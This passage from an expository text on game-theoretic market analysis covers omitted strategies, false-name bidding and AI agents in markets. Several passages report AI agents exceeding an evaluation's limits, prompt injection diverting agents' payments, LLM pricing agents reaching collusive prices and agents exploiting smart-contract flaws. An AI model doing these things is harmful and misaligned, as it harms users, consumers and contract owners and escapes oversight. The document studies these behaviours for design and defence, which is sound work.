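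This is hard to detect from the regret of the analyst's equilibrium. Against a rival who bids 0.7 of their value, a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b/0.7$, so the best bid is again half of one's value. No bidding rule earns more than 0.119, and full-game regret is only 0.019. An analyst could confirm that figure with the verification methods described earlier and still overestimate revenue by 0.133, seven times the regret.

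### Why regret understates the error in revenue

A regret of 0.019 is 19 percent of a bidder's payoff here, so a careful analyst would keep searching. But the error in revenue shrinks much more slowly than regret does. If both bidders offer a fraction $k$ of at least one half, then

$$\text{regret}=\frac{(2k-1)^2}{12k},\qquad \text{error in revenue}=\frac{2k-1}{3}.$$

Regret depends on the square of the distance from the true equilibrium, while the error in revenue is proportional to the distance. At $k=0.54$, a bidder could gain only 0.001 by switching, less than 1 percent of their payoff, yet revenue is 8 percent too high. A bidder who bids slightly above the best bid pays more but also wins more often, so the two effects almost cancel, while the seller's revenue rises with no offsetting effect.

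Regret also measures only the gain from the first player's move. A bidder who switches from 0.7 to 0.5 gains 0.019, and the seller's revenue falls from 0.467 to 0.410. The other bidder then gains 0.042 by making the same switch, more than twice the first bidder's gain, and revenue falls to 0.333.

Regret therefore measures a player's incentive to switch strategies, not how far the outcome shifts once players respond to one another. An analyst can gauge the possible error in the outcome by computing revenue for every profile whose regret is below some limit. When both bidders offer the same fraction, any fraction from about 0.33 to 0.70 has a full-game regret of at most 0.019, and revenue across that range runs from about 0.22 to 0.47. The second-price auction's revenue of 0.333 is well inside the revenue range, so an analyst cannot tell from the regret figure which auction earns more.

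### A verdict that survives

Suppose the seller's alternative is a fixed price of 0.25, with a coin toss if both bidders want to buy. The seller makes a sale unless both values are below the price $p$, so revenue is $p(1-p^2)$, or 0.234 at this price. The longer strategy list changes the bidders' strategies and lowers the first-price auction's predicted revenue from 0.467 to 0.333, but the auction still earns more than the fixed price.

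At a fixed price of 0.58, the seller collects 0.385. The auction then ranks first under the short strategy list and second under the longer one.

The same omission may not affect another measure. If both bidders offer the same fraction of their values, the one with the higher value wins, so the first-price auction allocates the good efficiently whether that fraction is 0.7 or 0.5. An analyst who cared only about efficiency would have reached the right verdict with the short list.

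### Checking a comparison of rules

An analyst can test whether a verdict depends on the list with the following procedure:

1. **Extend the list separately under each rule.** Search for profitable deviations from each rule's own equilibria, and add any that the search finds.
2. **Solve each game again** and recompute revenue, efficiency or whatever the verdict depends on.
3. **Drop candidates one at a time** and solve again, to see whether the verdict rests on a single strategy.
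4. **Compare all the equilibria found.** Set the worst result under one rule against the best under the other, and then the reverse.
5. **Report the search effort for each rule,** as for any failed search.

Using the same strategy list under every rule can be unfair, because a strategy that suits one auction can be useless in another. Suppose the analyst also uses 0.7 and 0.9 in the second-price auction. Bidding closer to one's value is better there, so both bidders choose 0.9 and the seller collects 0.300. The first-price auction now appears to earn 56 percent more. Adding 0.5 to both lists cuts first-price revenue to 0.333 but leaves second-price revenue unchanged, because 0.5 is a poor bid in that auction. The first-price auction still falsely appears to earn 11 percent more, and this gap disappears only when the analyst adds "bid your full value" to the second-price list.

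Unequal effort can therefore bias the comparison in either direction. In this example, better bidding lowers revenue in the first-price auction and raises it in the second-price auction. If the analyst searches thoroughly under only one of the rules, the first-price auction looks too good, whichever rule that is. But if the original second-price list had contained the right strategy and the first-price list had contained only strategies that bid too little, the error would have favored the second-price auction.

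Dropping candidate strategies requires no new simulations, but it cannot replace the search for new strategies. With 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the first-price list, dropping 0.5 raises revenue from 0.333 to 0.467, while dropping either of the others changes nothing. The tie with the second-price auction therefore depends on 0.5 being listed. With only 0.7 and 0.9 listed, dropping 0.7 gives revenue of 0.600 and dropping 0.9 gives 0.467. Both exceed the second-price auction's 0.333, so this check would not reveal that the verdict favoring the first-price auction is false.

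A strategy list can omit a better response even when the listed strategy comes from experts. *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) describes a program that computes best responses and applies it to a supply chain with two producers, each of whom knows only their own cost. Researchers had proposed a hand-coded bidding strategy for such supply chains in 2000. The program found a better response to it, which proves that the strategy is not an equilibrium. A designer who evaluated the auction by having both producers follow that strategy would have relied on behavior that each producer had a reason to abandon.

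### Storage costs in a supply-chain game

In the supply-chain tournament described earlier, adding one more strategy changed the apparent effect of the rules. The pricing rule in the 2003 version caused the rush to buy on the first day. A supplier with all its capacity free charged half the base price, so components were never cheaper than on that day.

In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues modelled this choice with two versions of their own program, an aggressive one that placed large orders on the first day and a baseline that treated the first day like any other. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each manufacturer chose the aggressive version with probability 0.82 and lost an average of 9.59 million dollars. On this evidence, the pricing rule leads manufacturers to overbuy and lose heavily.

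Their third strategy was to block the early orders. On the first day, the program asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component it made, which is 170 days of capacity. The supplier reserved that capacity while making its offer, so requests it handled later that day got little. The program then accepted only what the supplier could deliver by day 30.

When one manufacturer always used the blocking strategy and the other five chose between aggressive and baseline, there were two symmetric equilibria among those five, with average profits of $5.92 million and $7.01 million. When all six could choose freely among the three strategies, Estelle and colleagues found an equilibrium in which each manufacturer used the blocking strategy, which the first model had omitted, with probability 0.58.

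The profits of $5.92 million and $7.01 million come from games with one guaranteed blocker, so they don't measure what manufacturers earn in the three-strategy equilibrium. The tournament provides weak evidence that profits were higher in games with blocking. Programs averaged a profit of $3.97 million in semifinal and final games with blocking and a loss of $4.02 million in those without it, but the difference was only marginally significant.

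The organizers later changed several rules to discourage early buying, but entrants kept doing it. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, asked whether a higher charge for storing components would have stopped them. They estimated how equilibrium purchases depend on the charge, and found that higher charges reduced early buying but that no reasonable charge was likely to reduce it enough. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (Gatchel and Wellman, 2026) reports that the 2006 study compared five charges and that none deterred early buying without sacrificing profitability.

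An omitted strategy could overturn this verdict if it led players to buy much less at the start. The blocking strategy shows that this could happen. In the second semifinals of 2003, first-day orders per supplier and component averaged 27,377 units in the group with blocking and 70,744 in the group without it. But Vorobeychik and colleagues have some protection that a purely simulated study lacks, because tournament entrants could write any program they liked and still bought early under the charge in force. For the other charges, the verdict depends on the analysts' own strategies.

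### Market makers and investors

Wah, Wright and Wellman (2017), in *Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions*, extended the study of market makers described earlier to find out when investors gain from having one. They solved each of 30 simulated markets separately, with and without a market maker. If they had kept investors' strategies fixed, they would have missed how investors responded to the market maker. In one market, the average profit that investors demanded per trade fell from 335 to between 63 and 111 when a market maker was present.

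Wah and colleagues built their list of 13 investor strategies in stages. For example, if the strategy with the lowest maximum demand appeared often in equilibrium, they might add one with a lower maximum. Extending the list in the same way would have exposed the error in the two-bidder auction, where the equilibrium was at the lowest fraction on the list.

They found between one and four equilibria in each game, apart from the trivial one in which nobody trades, and reported the effect of the market maker as a range. The table gives their results for four markets with 25 investors. The total includes both the market maker's profit and the investors' gains.

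| Average arrivals per investor | Investors' gains without a market maker | Investors' gains with one | Change for investors | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,041 to 1,351 | 1,593 to 1,596 | +242 to +555 | +527 to +875 |
| 12 | 13,697 to 15,543 | 14,275 to 14,406 | −1,268 to +709 | +681 to +2,608 |
| 20 | 14,041 | 14,174 | +133 | +517 |
| 6, with more varied private values | 17,334 | 16,443 to 16,608 | −891 to −726 | +1,073 to +1,583 |

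In the second market, an analyst who found only one equilibrium of each game could have reported that investors lose 1,268 or that they gain 709. The total rises whichever equilibria one compares.

Across the study, the finding that market makers raise the total is much more robust than any general claim about investors. The total rose in all 18 markets with 25 investors and in all but four of the markets with 66. Investors clearly gained in nine of the 18 smaller markets and clearly lost in two, while in the other seven the result depended on the equilibrium.

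The size of a change also matters. In the third market, investors gain 133, less than 1 percent, so a small change in how they trade could reverse the result. Tests with trained traders, described earlier, found gains of about 1 percent from leaving equilibria of this kind. It would take a much larger change to reverse the result in the first market.

Competition between market makers gave the clearest result for investors. In all seven markets where Wah and colleagues tried two market makers, every equilibrium they found was better for investors, and had a higher total surplus, than any equilibrium with one market maker or none. The result holds whichever of these equilibria are compared, but a missing strategy could still overturn it.

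The study also extended the strategy list from a 2015 version. The main finding held, but the link between short trading periods and the benefit to investors became less clear. Wah and colleagues suggest this is because the longer list includes strategies in which investors always hold out for their full profit, which leaves more for a market maker to do even in long sessions. They also changed how investors arrive and ran more simulations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new strategies.

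The market maker's seven strategies each keep a fixed gap between buying and selling prices. Wah and colleagues tried some simple strategies that adjust the gap and found none that did better, but they acknowledge that more sophisticated ones might. A stronger strategy could earn its extra profit at the investors' expense, so omitting it is more likely to distort the results for investors than the combined results for investors and the market maker.

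### Choosing a reserve price

Gatchel and Wellman extended the list of strategies and then chose the auction rules again. In the auctions they studied, five advertisers compete for four slots on a search page. The publisher sets a *reserve*, the lowest bid that can win a slot after an adjustment for the quality of the ad. Advertisers bid, see the provisional result, and may then try to change their bids, but a change doesn't always arrive in time.

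In a 2025 version of the work, Gatchel and Wellman started with six strategies. An advertiser could first bid its full value, 4 less or 8 less, and then either keep that bid or try to replace it with the best reply to the provisional result. They trained a neural network to predict payoffs at different reserves and searched for the reserve with the highest revenue at equilibrium. Then they used the network to build a new strategy, which divides advertisers into five groups by the highest adjusted bid they could afford and gives each group whichever of the six strategies suits it best. In all four runs, advertisers in the top group started 8 below their value and then tried to adjust.

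The new strategy was profitable against the old equilibrium in every run. After Gatchel and Wellman added it and solved the game again, the best reserve changed, in one case from 4.60 to 3.60. Choosing the reserve again raised revenue in three of the four runs, for example from 8.773 to 8.911, or 1.6 percent. Both figures are revenues when advertisers can use the new strategy, and both are below the roughly 9.0 predicted from the six-strategy game. Adding the strategy showed that the original forecast was too high, and the new reserve recovered part of the difference.

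Adding a second strategy of the same kind made no clear difference. This is encouraging, but the test is limited because both new strategies only recombine bids that were already available, and neither lets an advertiser start 2 or 6 below its value. The 2026 version's ten strategies include those bids, and revenue is highest at reserves between about 6 and 8. Other changes between the versions may account for some of this shift, so it is suggestive evidence that the list still mattered.

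The 2026 version also shows why an analyst should compare several equilibria and report how much effort went into each setting. Using only the first equilibrium found was unreliable because neighboring reserves sometimes led to different equilibria, which made revenue jump from one reserve to the next. Gatchel and Wellman therefore averaged over all the equilibria they could confirm.

They trained their networks only on reserves up to 8 but used them to evaluate reserves up to 15. One type of network predicted payoffs averaged over all advertisers. When checked by simulation, fewer than 2 percent of its proposed equilibria failed at reserves up to 8, but about 44 percent failed above 8. That left at least 51 reserves with no confirmed equilibrium, so a second peak in revenue near 11 remained possible. The other type also took an advertiser's value and ad quality as inputs. It remained accurate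 at high reserves and placed the best reserve below 9.

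## When AI participants can find strategies nobody listed

A publisher who chooses a reserve price today will face whatever bidding programs advertisers can build next year. A profitable deviation doesn't make the analyst's forecast wrong if nobody can find it. Analysts could once safely ignore many deviations because finding them took an expert or months of training. Capable AI systems make the search easier, and they keep improving after the analyst has finished.

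For a forecast, the relevant regret therefore covers the strategies that participants can find. Let $F_i$ be the set that player $i$ can find with the tools, information and budget they have. Then

$$\epsilon_i^{F}(\sigma)=\max_{t\in F_i}u_i(t,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma).$$

If finding a strategy costs money, the player has to subtract that cost from the gain. This regret can rise as $F_i$ grows, so a forecast can be right when published and wrong a year later, even though the auction hasn't changed.

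In the painting auction where everyone offers 40 percent of their value, a better search within the rules can raise a bidder's gain from about 2 to at most 4, the full-game regret. That limit doesn't apply to a bidder who sees the rivals' sealed bids first or takes any other action the model left out. Capable agents sometimes take such actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines OpenAI agents that went beyond the intended limits of an evaluation.

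### One bidder with two names

Auction models usually give each bidder one account. In a *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) auction, bidders report what each bundle of goods is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner then pays the loss that their presence causes the other bidders. With one account each, bidders can do no better than to report their true values, whatever the others do. *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) shows that this guarantee fails when a bidder can open several accounts, for example with extra email addresses.

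Suppose two goods, A and B, are for sale. You value each at 4, so the pair is worth 8 to you. Your only rival bids 5 for the pair and nothing for either good alone. The first two rows of the table follow an example in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, and the third extends it.

| Your bids | You win | You pay | Your payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name: 8 for the pair | A and B | 5 | 3 |
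| Two names: 4 for A, 4 for B | A and B | 1 + 1 | 6 |
| Two names: 5 for A, 5 for B | A and B | 0 | 8 |

If you bid under one name, you pay 5, because you keep the rival from winning a pair worth 5 to it. If you split the bid between two names, one bids 4 for A and the other bids 4 for the other item. Without the first name, the rival would win the pair, so the other bidders would get a total value of 5. With it, they get only the 4 reported by your second name. The first name therefore pays the difference, 1, and so does the second. If both names bid 5, removing either one leaves the others' total at 5, so neither pays anything.

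When each bidder has one account, truthful bidding has a full-game regret of zero, and a verification program would correctly confirm it. With a second account, you could gain 5 in this example, and the seller would get nothing instead of 5. The goods can also go to the wrong bidder. If you valued each good at only 2, the rival should win the pair, but you could still take both goods for free by bidding 5 under each of two false names.

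Whether the trick works depends on what the rivals want. Suppose instead that the rival wants only one good, and would pay 3 for either. Under one name you would again win both goods, and pay 3 in total. Under two names you would pay 3 for each good, or 6 in total. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that false names never help in a VCG auction if the other bidders' combined valuation is *submodular*, meaning that an extra good is never worth more to them when they already have more goods. The valuation of the rival who wanted the pair is not submodular, because the first good adds nothing and the second adds 5.

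A designer who blocks one omitted action may still miss a similar one. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies a bidder who submits bids under several names, sees who won and at what price, and then withdraws the bids made under some of those names. Auction rules that stop ordinary false-name bidding may not stop this, because the bidder has more options.

People used false names before AI agents existed, but agents make them easier to use, because an owner can run 50 copies of an agent instead of operating 50 accounts by hand. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that the usual ways of proving that an account belongs to a unique person, such as biometric checks, don't work for agents, because an agent has no body and copying it takes almost no resources. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers could identify only about 17,000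 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 90 agents per person. This doesn't show that the owners were manipulating anything, but a model that treated every account as an independent participant would have been badly wrong.

### Strategies written by language models

Better play within the modelled actions is easier to study, because researchers can use a language model to generate the best responses added in each round. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Google DeepMind researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each new strategy as a Python program. In every round, the model received the rules, instructions for writing a valid program, and the code or a description of the opponents in the current equilibrium. Some versions let it revise its program after seeing the score.

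One test game was rock-paper-scissors repeated 1,000 times, which rewards a player for spotting patterns in the opponent's moves. After 20 rounds of the loop, the researchers tested the resulting strategies against 43 programs from past human competitions, none of which they had used during those rounds. The table shows the average score per match and the loss to whichever program did best.

| How the strategies were produced | Average score | Loss to the best opponent |
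|---|---|---|
| Model saw opponents' code and could revise | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Model saw descriptions, one attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Model saw nothing about opponents, one attempt | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |

The researchers accept that Gemini had probably read about rock-paper-scissors strategies in training. But the second and third rows suggest that it did more than recall them, since information about the opponents cut the worst loss by nearly nine-tenths. Its best program was still a strong version of a known kind of strategy, though Gemini wrote it much faster than a person could. The program ran 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and gave the most weight to those that had recently been right. The programs that won the human competitions also kept many predictors and switched among them. The worst loss is only a lower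 bound on exploitability.

Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, used a similar loop to look for weaknesses. One player writes programs to solve a puzzle, and the other writes programs to generate hard puzzles. In one puzzle, items arrive one at a time and the solver must pack them into as few bins as possible. After a few rounds, a generator was producing sequences that looked easy to pack at first but left scattered gaps that later items couldn't fill.

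They then tested the solvers on a difficult public benchmark in which items arrive from smallest to largest. A solver that the same model had written for a fixed source of puzzles used 40 percent more bins than the theoretical minimum, no better than a textbook rule. The solver from the loop used 12 percent more than the minimum. The fixed set of test cases had therefore failed to reveal a large weakness that an adaptive opponent helped to correct. This is good evidence that language models can find weaknesses outside an analyst's list, but weaker evidence that they can find ones unknown to experts, who have studied bin packing for decades.

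### Agents that buy, sell and set prices

Participants in markets run by AI agents can take many actions that a table of prices would leave out. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants, each represented by a language model. Customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay.

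The customers' agents took the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and hardly ever took the third. In most of the tests, replying first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as replying late. A restaurant could therefore do better by buying a faster computer server than by lowering its prices. An analyst who listed only menus and prices as strategies would have missed this, much as the trading simulators with equal turns left out the value of a fast algorithm.

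Bansal and colleagues also tried five kinds of manipulation in the businesses' descriptions, including invented awards and *prompt injection*, text that poses as an instruction to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but with GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the manipulator. The researchers wrote these manipulations themselves, and the businesses' agents didn't learn from one sale to the next, so the experiment shows that such strategies can be profitable but not that agents would discover them. It also suggests that AI participants can overlook very simple improvements, such as waiting for a second offer.

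The pricing experiments come closer to showing discovery. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. Both told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned cooperation. Prices typically ended above the single-period equilibrium, and with one set of instructions the firms' total profit came close to what a monopolist would earn. A 2026 revision reports that the results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2, and it reports similar behaviour in first-price auctions.

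On average, the agents responded to a rival's price cut with lower prices for several periods. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, it set higher prices, so the prospect of retaliation was part of the cause. Economists have known since at least the 1970s that threats of this kind can support high prices, and earlier learning programs arrived at similar behaviour after long training. The language models found this known strategy faster, without such training.

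The analyst could not have detected the high-price outcome by measuring regret. If both firms charge the one-period equilibrium price in every period, neither can gain by deviating alone, even in the repeated game. An analyst who listed only fixed prices would have found this equilibrium and correctly measured its regret as zero. The high-price outcome relies on strategies that respond to past prices, so if it is an equilibrium, it is one that the analyst's list would have missed. To forecast prices, the analyst would have to consider which equilibrium the agents are likely to reach, as well as whether they would leave the one already found.

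High prices are also less robust than these results might suggest. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents set prices about 22 percent above the one-period equilibrium. With three such agents the figure was 36 percent, but with five it was only 3 percent. Language models paired with Q-learning programs kept prices near competitive levels.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. One type of agent revised its prices every 25 periods after reading a summary of its own results. Against four standard learning algorithms, it took 71 to 72 percent of the two firms' total profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. Its advantage came from speed rather than a new idea, since a simple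 formula that favours recently profitable prices and disfavours increases reproduced most of its behaviour.

Another type of agent set a new price every period. In one run, an algorithm that learned from its rival's posted prices beat this agent and took 71 percent of the profit. In other markets, the agent produced the least familiar behaviour in these experiments, which Bichler and colleagues call *anchor-and-harvest*. One agent keeps its price high, the other learns to charge a little less, and the first occasionally cuts its price to collect some sales before raising it again. An analyst looking for a stationary equilibrium could easily leave this strategy out. It may be a variation on a known pattern, since economists have long described cycles of undercutting that end with a jump back to a high price.

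### Flaws in smart contracts

The clearest evidence of unlisted strategies comes from *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. The code defines every legal move, so the contract is a base game that anyone can read. It allows many more uses than its developers have in mind.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, tested AI agents on copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found the same two flaws. In one contract, a function meant only to calculate a user's reward also added tokens to the user's account every time somebody called it. The other contract let anyone claim fees if the creator had not named a recipient. A real attacker used the second flaw four days after the agents found it.

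The attacks were worth \$3,694 together, and one pass over all the contracts with GPT-5 cost \$3,476. The average profit was only \$109 per flaw, but the search had already paid for itself in 2025. For the contracts' owners, these were new strategies, since apparently nobody had listed them, but the underlying mistakes, such as a missing check on who may withdraw money, are familiar to security researchers.

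Xiao and colleagues also used 405 contracts that people had already robbed, and ten models together produced working attacks on 207 of them. Those results mainly measure how well the models rebuild known attacks, some of which may have been in their training data. To avoid that problem, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 attacks reported after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview took \$35 million in simulation, against about \$20 million for the next-best model, and was the only model to break all 12 contracts. On one of them, Makina, every other model failed in all eight attempts. An auditor relying on any of those models with the same budget would have passed the contract as safe.

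### Who searches better

The analyst can run the same models before launch, with the advantages of moving first, testing every participant's position, and being able to rewrite the rules when a deviation turns up. Tools for this already exist. Xiao and colleagues designed their test to let developers check a contract before releasing it, and each run on a new contract cost \$1.22 on average.

Once a flaw is found, it still has to be repaired. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on contracts from 541 real attacks. The best scores were 43.7 percent for exploiting flaws, 37.5 percent for detecting them and 23.4 percent for repairing them. The three tasks have different grading rules, so the small gap between exploiting and detecting means little. The low score for repairs is more informative, because a successful repair had to block the attack and still let legitimate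 transactions through. An auction designer faces the same difficulty when trying to block a deviation without spoiling the auction for honest bidders.

Participants usually have more attempts than the analyst. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain deviation. An analyst who makes 500 independent attempts will miss it 61 percent of the time, while participants who make 10,000 between them will almost certainly find it. If the participants all use copies of one model, their chance is lower than this calculation suggests, because the copies share blind spots and their attempts are not independent. But participants can use different systems, and once one of them finds the deviation, others can copy it, as Go players did with the attack on KataGo.

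AI participants may know things the analyst doesn't, such as their own costs, their relations with other bidders, or which accounts belong to the same owner. The analyst's simulated participants have only the information the analyst thought to give them. A real participant can also justify spending far more to find a deviation worth a million dollars than most analysts can spend looking for it, and can use models that didn't exist when the analyst searched. For these reasons, an analyst's failure to find a profitable deviation with a current model is better evidence about the first months of a market than about later years.

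### Designing for strategies that nobody has listed

**Rules with a dominant strategy** make the analyst less dependent on a list of strategies. If truthful bidding is best whatever the others do, a more capable bidder can't gain by finding a cleverer bid, and the analyst doesn't have to predict how rivals will play. The VCG example shows that this protection covers only the actions included in the model. Even a fixed price can be exploited if two people want to buy and the seller picks the winner at random. A buyer who enters the draw under two names raises their chance from one-half to two-thirds.

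A designer can look for rules that also withstand false names, but Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved that no combinatorial auction with such rules can always give the goods to the bidders who value them most. The designer can also charge for each account. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) examines how large such costs must be to deter false identities in a more complex market. In the two-good example, a fee above 5 for the second account would be enough. But the right fee depends on values that the seller doesn't know, and a high fee also drives away small, honest bidders.

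*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system designed to make the number of identities an attacker creates irrelevant. Each trust relationship between agents has a limited capacity, and every payment uses some of it up. The honest agents' possible loss therefore depends on how much trust they have extended to the attacker's accounts, and extra accounts that trust only one another don't increase it. The loss stayed within its limit in tests with up to 10,000 false identities. The approach is attractive because the designer doesn't need to know what the attacker will do with the accounts, but it limits only this kind of loss.

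**A smaller action space** gives agents fewer strategies to search, but the designer has to remove the right part. Bichler and colleagues found that prices stayed high when agents had to choose from 21 prices instead of any price. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the detailed price history with a summary, lowered prices much more. There were only five runs of each variation and the results varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Limiting this information is hard to enforce in real markets, where sellers can read one another's prices on public websites.

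Other restrictions look more practical. A marketplace could hold all proposals for a minute, then deliver them together, which would remove the reward for replying first. It could also replace free-text descriptions with fixed fields, leaving less room for prompt injection. But businesses could then describe only what the fields cover, and agents are appealing partly because they can discuss unusual requests.

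**A staged launch** tests the rules with real participants while possible losses are small. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes thinking of agent markets as sandboxes that can be more or less separate from the human economy. A designer could start with a well-separated market and open it gradually.

Small stakes also weaken this plan, because they give participants little reason to search. Finding a flaw cost about \$1,700 in 2025. At that cost, nobody looking for profit would search for a flaw that could earn only \$1,000. If nobody exploited a flaw during the trial, that would show little about what would happen when the same flaw was worth \$1 million. The designer can correct for this by offering a reward for any profitable deviation, set closer to what the deviation would earn after the full launch.

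**Repeating the analysis when new models appear** directly addresses the growth of $F_i$. The analyst uses the new model to search again for better responses to the old equilibrium, adds any it finds, and solves the game again. The Makina result shows why the old search can't replace the new one. Repeating the analysis works best if analysts get the model before participants do. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group that included cyber defenders, and Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. An auction house could use that time to change its rules before the next sale. The owner of a smart contract that can't be changed could only warn users to withdraw their money.
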